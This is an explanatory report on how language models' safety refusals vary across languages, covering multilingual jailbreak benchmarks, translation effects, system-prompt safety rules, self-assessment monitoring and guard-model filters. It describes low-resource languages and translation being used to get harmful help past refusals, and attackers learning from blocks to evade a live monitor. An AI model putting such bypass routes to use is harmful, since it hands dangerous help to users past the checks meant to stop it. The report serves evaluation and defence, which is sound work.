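The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- θⱼ, the model's robustness in English.
- δⱼL, how much more or less robust this model is in language L.
- βᵢ, how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γL, how much harder language L makes requests in general.
- τᵢL, the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language, after allowing for everything else.
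- αᵢ, how sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones.

When robustness equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering safely. Suppose α is 2.7 (close to the study's average), the model's robustness is 0.9 and the request's difficulty is −0.4. In English, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2.7 × 1.3), or about 97%. In a language with a general difficulty of 0.1, it falls only to 96%. If the request also has a gap τ of 1.5 in that language, the chance drops to 31%.

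The answers alone are not enough to tell whether Swahili is harder in general or each request just happens to be a little harder in Swahili. The researchers therefore set δ, γ and τ to zero in English and picked the 40 requests with the most similar results across languages as "anchors". They assumed that τ was close to zero for the anchors and small for the other 275 requests unless the answers clearly showed otherwise. One weakness is that they chose the anchors from the same answers that the formula is meant to explain. In simulations, the method worked well when some requests were harder outside English and others easier, but it did worse than picking anchors at random when half the requests were harder and none were easier.

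With this method, 17% to 27% of the non-anchor requests in most languages were harder than in English by more than the language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and 44% in Javanese.

A single robustness score per model makes sense only if a model that refuses one type of harm usually refuses the others. This was largely true in MultiJail, where the strongest common factor behind the answers was 7.4 times as large as the next. The researchers required a ratio of at least 3. On XSafety, their second test, the ratio was only 3.3.

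The formula can also predict results that the researchers held back. Given one safe and one unsafe result, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time, or 88% when the researchers held back a whole language. But a version without τ did equally well on the missing language, because request-specific gaps can't be estimated without testing in that language. A deployer can therefore use results from other languages to find requests that are generally risky for a model, but needs tests in Hausa to find the ones that fail only in Hausa.

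### How much translation explains

Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translated requests, 315 each in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, or 11% in all, even though the original translators were also native speakers. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about heating a car. A question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling them medicine.

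These two errors made the models look less safe. Only 43% of answers to the Bengali car request were counted as safe, as were 70% of answers to the medicine question. The softer wording probably no longer triggered refusals, but the judge still marked many of the answers as harmful. Translation errors can therefore raise or lower a model's score.

One request can also distort the results for a whole category. Theft had the largest request-specific gaps of any type of harm, but seven of the nine largest gaps in the study came from the car request, each in a different language. Theft's large gaps are therefore weak evidence that refusals about theft in general transfer badly between languages.

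Over the whole test, translation quality was only weakly related to safety. The correlation between the native speakers' ratings and the safety of the answers was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two automatic quality measures gave correlations between 0.11 and 0.21. Quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. However, most of these translations were good, so the test cannot show how much bad translations affect safety. The result is therefore no reason to trust unchecked machine translation into smaller languages.

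Some requests were translated perfectly but still showed a very large gap between languages. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a possible cultural reason for 12. One Bengali request, for example, asked for an American politician's Social Security number, an identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. Five of the 12 also sounded less threatening, less specific, or more or less formal in the other language. The researchers consider culture a plausible contributor, but 30 requests are too few to confirm it.

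### Models that were least safe in English

In the Stanford study, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, a result the researchers call the "English reversal". By contrast, earlier work by Deng and colleagues, described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content from a model. GPT models in the Stanford study often followed this earlier pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

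If language made no difference, English would still come out worst for one or two of the 16 models by chance. It did so for six, although four of those are closely related versions of Grok. DeepSeek's reversal probably rests on a few requests, given an overall unsafe rate of about 3%. Grok's is much larger:

| Language | Unsafe answers from Grok | After removing blocked and uncomprehending answers | Answers showing incomprehension |
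|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% | 0.6% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% | 1.8% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% | 0.7% |

The versions of Grok that do not reason before answering account for most of the difference. They gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the versions that reason.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether incomprehension explained the gap in Grok's answers. It affected 2.2% of them, too few to account for the gap. The check was coarse because it counted any answer that engaged with the content as understood, even a vague one. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) uses finer labels, which separate refusals from generic answers, misunderstandings and garbled text. Still, the Stanford researchers also read 300 answers from the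 models that did worst in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, which confusion does not easily explain.

The Grok result does not rule out that other models fail to understand requests. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The paper warns that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflects poor understanding. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood requests well and rarely gave harmful help in English, Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin. In the Stanford study, GPT-4o mini was the least safe GPT model and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the safest Gemini model.

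A judge model that detects harm more easily in English could also produce a reversal. Three judge models agreed with one another less in Javanese and Bengali (Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) than in English (0.78). Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised the rate from 28.8% to 32.7% for the least safe Grok configuration and from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o mini. Shifts of that size could reorder models whose scores are close, but they are much smaller than the 17-point gap between English and Bengali in the non-reasoning versions of Grok.

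Another possibility is that requests written in English work best in English. Zhang and colleagues reply that unfamiliar, translated wording should make models less safe in other languages, but these models were safer in them. That reply is incomplete, because translation can also weaken a harmful request, as seems to have happened to Lee and colleagues' disguised attacks in Korean. A better reply is that every model received the same requests, and no GPT or Gemini configuration was least safe in English. Weaker translations might widen Grok's gap, but they would not explain why other families lack one.

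On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. That total is similar to MultiJail's, but the configurations differed, with eight Grok configurations dropping out of the group and eight GPT configurations joining it. The researchers took only one answer per request this time, so chance may explain some of the change. English can evidently be the least safe language outside MultiJail too, but a deployer should not treat this as a fixed trait of any model family.

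The researchers suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently. The non-reasoning versions of Grok have an average θ, the formula's measure of robustness in English, of −0.36, against 0.92 for all configurations, and they do better in most other languages than in English. The low θ describes this reversal but doesn't explain it. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models treat requests that would shift power, also found that each model favours different languages. Differences in training could explain both findings, but neither study tested this directly. xAI could look for the cause inside Grok, and outside researchers could look for it inside DeepSeek.

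### Ten models in 79 languages

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure, the bypass rate, is the percentage of requests answered safely in English that were answered unsafely in a low-resource language. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

The risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models. Bad translations may explain some of this similarity, since every model receives the same faulty text. The differences between models in this pattern remained after all of Migone's checks, so they are better evidence about the models themselves.

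The project appears to come from Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and evaluations. Welo Data (2026) announced that Migone would present research with nearly the same title, and Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes a test with the same numbers of models and languages. If this is the same study, as seems likely, the models date from 2025 or earlier. The company has a commercial interest in finding that developers need more multilingual testing.

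Its test used requests from five existing collections, including MultiJail. Commercial systems translated them into each language, people checked samples, and an automated grader judged more than 210,000 answers, which works out to roughly 266 requests per language. In Niger-Congo languages, the family that includes Swahili and Yoruba, and in Nilo-Saharan languages, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher than in low-resource Indo-European languages. For example, if 30% of answers were unsafe in a low-resource Indo-European language, about 41% to 45% would be unsafe in these languages. Word order had no meaningful effect, and the company thinks the pattern follows the amount of data available.

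Welo Data also found that the models whose unsafe rates rose most in low-resource languages, by 20 to 25 percentage points, had strong refusals in English. The rates of models that were unsafe in every language changed by less than 6 points. Because a small gap between languages can mean that a model is unsafe in all of them, the deployer also needs the unsafe rate in each language its customers use.

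Welo Data's public leaderboard, a separate test of nine models in 51 languages, is less useful for estimating the size of the problem. The company chose its 50 requests to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages, and it favoured languages with large gaps when choosing the 35 low-resource ones. It reports that every model became less safe outside English, but these choices made that result much more likely.

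Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone switched between three ways of restricting the comparison to requests that were safe in English, although the models' answers stayed the same. An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A answers 90 of 100 requests safely in English, and 27 of those fail in Yoruba, a bypass rate of 30%. Model B answers only 60 safely in English, and 15 of those fail in Yoruba, a rate of 25%, so B looks better. Both models answer 55 of the same requests safely in English, and of these, A fails on 11 in Yoruba and B on 14. The rates are then 20% and 25%, so A looks better. A's first rate was higher because A had also refused many harder requests in English, and some of those failed in Yoruba.

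### Why the pictures differ

The 79-language study's main measure, the bypass rate, could not show that a model is less safe in English than in another language. It leaves out every request that fails in English, which sets the English failure rate to zero. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 35 of 100 requests in English and 19 in Bengali, much like the non-reasoning versions of Grok. If 13 of those 19 also failed in English, the bypass rate counts only the other 6, out of the 65 requests that the model handled safely in English. The result is 9%, although the model is much safer in Bengali overall. A customer who writes only in Bengali would get unsafe answers to 19% of the requests.

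The tests also cover different languages. Only three of the ten languages in the Stanford test were low-resource, while all of Migone's were except English. The label itself varies between tests. Deng and colleagues count Bengali and Swahili as low-resource, but Welo Data's leaderboard puts both in the medium group. A finding that a model is safe "in low-resource languages" may therefore not apply to Wolof or Dinka.

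Differences between models may matter even more. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored several newer and larger models on 670 requests in each of four languages, with 1.00 as the safest possible score. It gives one score for English and one for all four languages together. Because the combined score includes English, it understates the drop in the other three. The last column below removes English from the average:

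| Model | English | All four languages | Other three languages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score so high that the test can't show much difference between languages. DeepSeek V3.2 was slightly safer outside English, as deepseek-chat was in the Stanford study, but Grok 4.3 showed no overall difference. The recalculated drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 0.16, compared with the published 0.12. An average over three languages can hide a bad result in one of them.

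### Developers' figures and missing languages

Developers also publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has sections on harmful requests, harmless requests, factual honesty in several languages, and deference to governments in local languages. None of its section headings concerns refusals by language, so a deployer has to look for that information in the results for harmful and harmless requests. According to the introduction, the model has a lower rate of excessive refusals than other recent Claude models. A shop with Hausa-speaking customers can learn little from that comparison unless the detailed results include Hausa.

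A deployer comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should ask each of them for the unsafe-response rate, the over-refusal rate and the number of requests in every language tested, because an overall average can hide a high rate in one language. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of requests in each of 14 languages and 30% in a fifteenth, its average across languages is only about 3%. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks, reports that such averages are also common in published tests.

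The Stanford study's main test includes only one language from sub-Saharan Africa, Swahili, and leaves out Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Somali. Public bodies have also tested only a limited set of languages. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testers translated more than 6,000 requests into ten languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

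The forum also warns about dialects, languages written in another script and messages that mix languages. A customer in Nairobi may well write half a sentence in Swahili and the rest in English, and a test that scores each language separately would not cover that message.

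## Instructions and translation around a closed model

If a closed model gives harmful help in Swahili, the deployer cannot retrain it but can change the text it receives. The deployer can write safety rules into the system prompt, translate the customer's message into English, or ask the model to restate or assess the message before answering. The evidence is much better for system prompts than for the other two methods.

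### What safety instructions changed in Claude Fable 5.1

The interface places the system prompt ahead of the customer's message, so the model's layers use the prompt's rules as they process the message. A rule against explaining how to make a poisonous gas makes a refusal more likely when a customer asks how, but doesn't guarantee it, so a long or cleverly framed message can outweigh the rule. Such a rule also may not be able to reproduce the effect of steering the model's activations.

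Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much a system prompt can do. Anthropic sent its models harmful and harmless requests from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It tested most models twice, once through the bare interface and once on its consumer product, claude.ai, with that product's system prompt. The production classifiers were off both times, so they did not cause the difference in results.

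Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave safe responses to 94.67% of harmful requests. On claude.ai the figure was 99.53%. Over-refusal rose from 0% to 0.34%. The table converts these rates, and those of three other models, into counts per 10,000 requests of each kind:

| Model | Unsafe answers, bare interface | Unsafe answers, claude.ai | Over-refusals, bare interface | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
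|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 533 | 47 | 0 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 366 | 146 | 9 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 333 | 80 | 59 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 306 | 46 | 1 | 59 |

Fable 5.1 was the least safe of the four on the bare interface and practically tied for safest on claude.ai. A deployer should therefore compare models under its own system prompt, because neither set of results predicts how a model will behave under different instructions.

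Many of the 533 unsafe answers may be less alarming than they sound. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 mainly on illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related practical detail. In one case it declined to give a dose for injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted such answers as failures, even though many discouraged drug use. A charity that advises drug users might want those answers, and a prompt that removed them would make its service worse.

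The prompt prevented 486 unsafe answers per 10,000 harmful requests and caused 34 more refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. But most products receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of a shop's 10,000 requests were harmful, the same rates would give about 5 fewer unsafe answers and 34 more refusals of harmless requests. The two numbers would be equal if about 6.5% of requests were harmful. The prompt can still be worth using, since an unsafe answer usually does more damage than a needless refusal. The shop would probably also see fewer than 34 needless refusals, because the harmless requests in the test all touched on sensitive subjects and most questions to a shop do not.

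Anthropic reports only averages over the seven languages, so all 47 unsafe answers could have come from one language. If each language had the same number of requests, that language's rate would be 3.3%. The seven are also large languages with plenty of text online, so the result is weak evidence about Swahili or Hausa.

The comparison also does not show which sentences of the claude.ai prompt reduced unsafe answers. The prompt covers other matters too, such as treating political views even-handedly. The whole prompt removed 91% of unsafe answers for Fable 5.1, but a deployer cannot assume that adding two lines about safety would do the same.

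These figures are for the model before Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. The new model's system card also has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A deployer moving to Fable 5.2 should read that chapter first and then rerun its own tests.

### Longer conversations

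Anthropic also tested whole conversations. Its policy experts described a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 played that user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 had these pass rates:

| Subject | Bare interface | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
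| Election integrity | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

Without any system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.3% of single requests about suicide and self-harm. A deployer that tested only single requests would have found almost no problems, even though the model mishandled four in ten conversations. The system prompt closed most of the gap between single requests and conversations, an improvement well outside the margins of error. It did not improve results on elections.

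Anthropic names the seven languages it used for the single requests but doesn't name any for the conversations, so the self-harm result may not hold outside English. Anthropic still advises developers who build on its API to add their own safeguards to the system prompt, particularly where users may be in distress.

### Writing the rules

The safety instructions that Anthropic describes from its own prompt are narrow. One steers Claude away from calling self-harm effective, even when the user says it is. Another is to avoid precise diet and nutrition figures once a conversation shows signs of disordered eating. Anthropic added the self-harm instruction shortly before launch to address weaknesses its policy experts had noticed, and found that it only partly solved them. In June, Anthropic had dealt with similar weaknesses in Fable 5 largely by updating the same prompt.

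The shop that sells cleaning products could write its rules in the same style:

- Do not explain how to combine products to make a harmful gas, whatever reason the customer gives.
- Do explain which products to store apart and what to do if someone has breathed in fumes.
- If you have declined something, do not supply it in pieces later in the conversation.
- Apply these rules in every language, including messages that mix languages.
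- When you decline, use the language of the customer's latest message, keep to two sentences, and offer the storage advice.

The second rule is meant to prevent over-refusal. The first and third respond to patterns Anthropic's reviewers saw in Fable 5.1. It was somewhat more easily swayed than its predecessor by framings such as an academic exercise, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

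Facts in the prompt need adapting to each country as well as translating. The claude.ai prompt refers people with eating disorders to an American helpline, which is little use to someone in Nairobi. The shop should list the poison-control and emergency numbers for every country it sells to, because the model may otherwise give a Swahili speaker an American number.

English is a sensible first choice for the rules. Lemofouet and colleagues review a study by Shen and colleagues, which found that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. Writing the rules in English keeps them in the model's strongest language, but the model may still apply them badly to a message in Hausa. The deployer can check this by testing English and Hausa versions of the rules on the same Hausa requests.

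Rules written in English can also cause the model to refuse in English. Claude typically replies in the language of the user's message, according to Anthropic's card, but it may choose the wrong language when the message is short or mixes languages. If the account settings show the customer's language, the shop can name that language in the prompt ("Reply in Swahili"), along with the script if the language has more than one. A native speaker can write the refusal sentence in advance, so the model does not have to compose one in a language it writes poorly.

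When the developer's classifier stops an answer, the model is no longer writing, so the system prompt has no effect on the wording. The shop's software has to recognise the marker and show its own message, which should be available in every language the shop serves.

### Testing the wording

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes people who ask for something harmful from people who mean no harm but could still get hurt, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug. A test of a system prompt should include requests from both groups, along with plainly harmless ones. At the shop, a customer who means no harm might want to mix two cleaners because one alone did not clear the drain.

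The deployer can then work through these steps in each language:

1. Run all the requests with no safety rules, to get a baseline.
2. Add the rules and run the same requests again, several times each.
3. Remove one rule at a time to find out which ones matter.
4. Adjust the wording on one half of the requests and take the final measurements on the other half, so that the rules do not merely fit the examples.
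5. Repeat the test with conversations of several turns.

The deployer should also record the language of every refusal and calculate a further rate:

correct-language rate = refusals in the customer's language / all refusals

A test of ordinary size can show that a prompt reduces unsafe answers but miss the over-refusals it causes. At Fable 5.1's rates, 300 harmful requests would produce about 16 unsafe answers without the prompt and one or two with it. But if the prompt makes the model refuse 0.34% of harmless requests, a test of 300 harmless requests has a 36% chance of finding no over-refusals. A test needs about 880 harmless requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

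Counting refusals alone can also mislead. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of 12 Indic languages in which prompts that required output in JSON, a machine-readable format, increased refusals without preventing attacks from succeeding. A developer who asks for structured output therefore has to check the content of the answers as well as the field marked "refused".

### Translating the request into English

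Translation puts the request into the language in which most models learned to refuse. If the shop's software translates both the question and the answer, the model never receives the Swahili text.

Translating messages into English can help only if the model refuses more reliably in English. GPT-4 did in 2023, but the non-reasoning versions of Grok in the Stanford study were less safe in English than in Bengali, so translating Bengali messages for them could well have made their responses less safe. The deployer should measure how reliably the model refuses in each language without translation before building a translation step.

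Bad translation uses up part of the gain. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 2% in English. If translation disguises one request in ten, and the model gives harmful help with half of those, the unsafe-response rate becomes

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

That is a clear improvement on 20%, but more than three times the rate the deployer saw in English.

Translation is especially likely to damage some kinds of content. One study in Lemofouet and colleagues' review found that harms built from several elements often change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss them. Another, on Hindi, found that standard machine translation corrupts code, formulas and web addresses, which matters to a shop whose customers ask about chemicals. That study used a large language model as the translator to avoid the damage, but a language model may refuse to translate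 a harmful message or tone it down, which hides the customer's intent from the model that has to judge it. Translation errors can also make a harmless question sound dangerous, and the customer is then refused.

Adding translation may reduce unsafe answers without improving how the model judges requests. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) attributes lower rates of harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor machine translation, not to stronger safeguards. The deployer should therefore send ordinary requests through the translation step too, and have native speakers judge whether the answers are useful. Those speakers should also read the translated refusals, because a customer may not recognise a badly translated refusal.

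Translation before a separate filter is less demanding, since the filter needs only a verdict and the model can still read the original message.

The two extra steps add cost and delay. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the shop uses it to translate a 100-token question and a 300-token answer, translation costs about $192 per 10,000 exchanges, excluding tokens for instructions or reasoning. Sending a 300-token set of safety rules with each question adds $24 over the same number of exchanges. At 50 tokens a second, translation also adds about eight seconds to each exchange, including two before the model can start. A dedicated translation service may be cheaper and faster, but it has to cover the shop's languages well.

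The shop can avoid translating the answer by sending the model both the original message and its English translation, with an instruction to judge them together and reply in the customer's language. The original can then supply meaning that the translation lost. This doesn't help if the model cannot read the original, and the quality of the reply depends on the model.

### Asking the model to restate or assess the request

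The deployer can also instruct the model itself to translate the request into English, decide whether the rules allow it, and then answer in the customer's language. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes recent defences that similarly tie the safety decision to English and the output to the user's language.

Wang, Tu and colleagues, who built XSafety, tested safety prompts on ChatGPT in 2023, including an instruction to think in English before answering in the original language. Prompting cut unsafe answers to non-English requests by more than 40%. ChatGPT had more room to improve than current models do, and models that always reason before answering may already do some of this without being told to. A deployer should compare the instruction with its ordinary safety rules rather than with no rules, because simple rules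 could have produced some of the same gains.

The shop can put everything into one request or split it into two. With one request, the restatement appears in the answer, and the software has to remove it before the customer sees it. With two, the first returns the restatement and a verdict, and the software sends the second only if the verdict is favourable. Splitting costs more and makes the customer wait, but it gives the shop a record of how the model interpreted each message. If the model restates a Swahili question about storing bleach as one about drinking it, the shop knows that the model misunderstood the question and that stricter rules won't fix the problem.

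If the shop uses a single request per message, a 40-token restatement adds about $16 to the cost of 10,000 requests at Fable 5.2's output price. The weakness is that the same model makes both decisions. If it misreads a Hausa message, its assessment will probably contain the same mistake. A customer can also write text intended to influence the assessment.

Anthropic uses a form of self-assessment that adds a short instruction after Claude replies, as described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the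 rest. Because the benchmark was another AI system's labels, the 78% measures agreement with that system and gives little information about harms that both miss. The headline figures are not broken down by language.

The method needs little extra computation for Anthropic because the conversation is already in the model's working memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the increase at under 2%. According to the same report, Anthropic trained Claude specifically for these assessments, so a deployer that only adds a similar instruction to its own prompt cannot count on the same accuracy.

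Using such a verdict to block answers is also harder than using it to select conversations for review. A 1% false-alarm rate would block 100 of every 10,000 harmless conversations, compared with 34 over-refusals per 10,000 harmless requests under the claude.ai prompt, though the figures come from different tests. According to the Chinese report, when Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could learn from each block what to change. A deployer trying self-assessment could therefore start by logging the verdicts, and have native speakers check a sample in each language before the software acts on any of them.

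## Separate filters on requests and answers

A guard model is separate from the model it protects, so it may correctly read a Hausa message that the protected model misreads, although both can be weak in the same languages. A guard works on text alone, so a deployer can choose, run and adjust one without the developer's help.

### Before the model, after it, or both

An input filter checks the customer's request before it reaches the closed model. If the filter flags the request, the model never receives it, which also saves the cost of generating an answer. An output filter checks the model's answer together with the request, because an answer like "here is the recipe" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

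Filtering requests is not enough on its own. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes conversations that escalate slowly and harmful instructions hidden in documents the model reads. A harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is can also lead to an answer that drifts into how to make it. A filter on answers can catch these cases. It should let refusals through, however harmful the request was, but flag an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives the instructions.

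People disagree more about which requests to stop than about which answers to stop, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Some test sets label borderline requests as safe because the model may handle them well, while others label them as requests to stop immediately. A shop with few malicious customers could set its request filter to stop only clear cases and leave borderline ones to the answer filter.

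### From a score to a decision

Many guard models are language models that write a verdict. *Llama Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes how Meta's Llama Guard 3 does this. The software puts the request, and the answer if there is one, into a template that lists 14 kinds of hazard. The model writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the hazards it found.

The software can also turn the verdict into a score. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* uses the probability of the verdict's first token as the "unsafe" score. The deployer can read this probability because it runs the guard itself, even if the closed model returns no probabilities. The deployer then picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms.

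With two thresholds, the deployer can treat uncertain cases differently from clear ones. The shop might block anything scoring above 0.95, allow anything below 0.60, and send the rest to a person. It could also replace an answer in the middle range with a prepared one, such as its advice on storing cleaning products. Human review works only if somebody on the team reads the language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them, rather than acting on those cases automatically.

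Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight guards, has a third label, "controversial", for texts between safe and unsafe. The Qwen Team trained a strict and a lenient version of the guard and gave this label to examples on which the two versions disagreed. A deployer can count controversial texts as unsafe (the strict setting) or as safe (the loose setting).

### Streaming answers

Many products show an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks only the full text may flag the answer after the customer has read the harmful part. Holding the answer back until it is complete avoids this, but the customer has to wait.

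The shop could run an ordinary guard repeatedly as the answer grows, but the guard would have to reread the whole answer so far each time. Checking a 320-token answer after every 32 tokens this way means reading 1,760 answer tokens in total. A streaming guard reads each token once and gives a new score after each one.

Early scores are unreliable because the same opening can lead to a refusal, a textbook summary or a recipe. Streaming guards therefore use rules that ignore isolated spikes. Qwen3Guard flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look bad. The English version of HaloGuard 2.0, an open-weight guard from the company Astroware AI, stops the answer at the first token t where

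pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ and pₜ ≥ 0.70

pₜ is the estimated probability that the answer so far is unsafe. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches answers that gradually become unsafe.

The Qwen Team had people mark the sentence where harm began in each of 813 answers. Qwen3Guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. The customer will still have seen any harmful tokens that came before the flag. Where no leak is acceptable, Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short buffer of tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-token buffer delays the answer by 0.4 seconds.

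A streaming guard can also learn to judge the request and ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs of answers, each with one harmful and one safe answer to the same request. It flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs and flagged both in 45.8%. Its first flag on a harmful answer typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Further training on matched pairs, followed by averaging the old and new weights, cut false alarms on English tests by 38%.

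The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 was trained with less information about where harm begins in an answer. Its main training data doesn't mark that point, so training treated every harmful answer as harmful from the first token. It also needs three high-scoring tokens in a row, so it can't flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a product receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the filter flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares a filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests (its recall) with one that catches 60%:

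| | 90% recall | 60% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.3% | 5.7% |

Even with the better filter, about eleven of every twelve flagged requests are harmless. Blocking every flagged request would turn away 9,990 customers with legitimate questions. Having a person review each one for a minute would take about 180 hours.

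The weaker filter misses four times as much harmful content but produces only 3% fewer flags. A deployer who tracks only the number of flags would probably not notice that recall had fallen this far in one language. To find out, they would have to test the filter with harmful requests in that language.

Most published results for guard models use the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

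F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The better filter would have an F1 of 94 out of 100 on a test in which half the requests are harmful, but only 15 on the million requests above. F1 is useful for comparing filters on the same test, but a deployer also needs the two error rates and an estimate of how common harmful requests are in its own product.

### Multilingual guard models

The scores below are for detecting harmful answers on a test with the same conversations in 17 languages. For each language, Qwen3Guard's score comes from the better of its two settings.

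| Guard | Languages claimed | Main training data | F1, English | F1, average of 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly 0.8B | 17 | PolyGuard's data | 87.1 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 119 | Human-written and synthetic text, partly machine-translated | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 17 | Machine-translated English data and real conversations | 77.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 | Human-annotated multilingual data | 69.7 | 65.8 |
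| Llama Guard 4 12B | 8 | The multilingual data of Llama Guard 3, plus images | 66.4 | 53.4 |

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced both the test and a training set of 1.91 million examples. Of these, 1.47 million were machine-translated from an English collection, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. Language models labelled the English examples, and each translation kept the label of its original. In a small check, people nearly always gave a text and its translation the same safety label. However, they agreed with one another only moderately about what was harmful (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement), so even a perfect score on such data would be weak evidence of a filter's accuracy.

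PolyGuard's developers tested it in all 17 languages they claim it supports, though the test data and most of the training data come from the same English collection. They say their data does not cover low-resource languages because they lacked good enough models for translating into them.

Qwen3Guard has the largest gap between languages claimed and languages tested. Its report gives results for requests in 40 languages and answers in 17, so at least 79 of the 119 claimed languages have no result of either kind. Chinese and English make up almost half of the 1.19 million training examples, while all the languages outside the top 13 share 5.6%, or about 67,000 examples. The report also averages the request results for 30 of the 40 languages, so a buyer cannot look up most of them separately.

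Llama Guard 4, the newest version, supports the same eight languages as Llama Guard 3, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. On the English test that Hugging Face reports, it catches 69% of harmful texts and flags 11% of harmless ones. It did worse than Llama Guard 3 on the 17-language test. Official support for a language also made little difference to scores on that test. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 69.2 in Russian, which it does not support, and 67.2 in Spanish, which it does.

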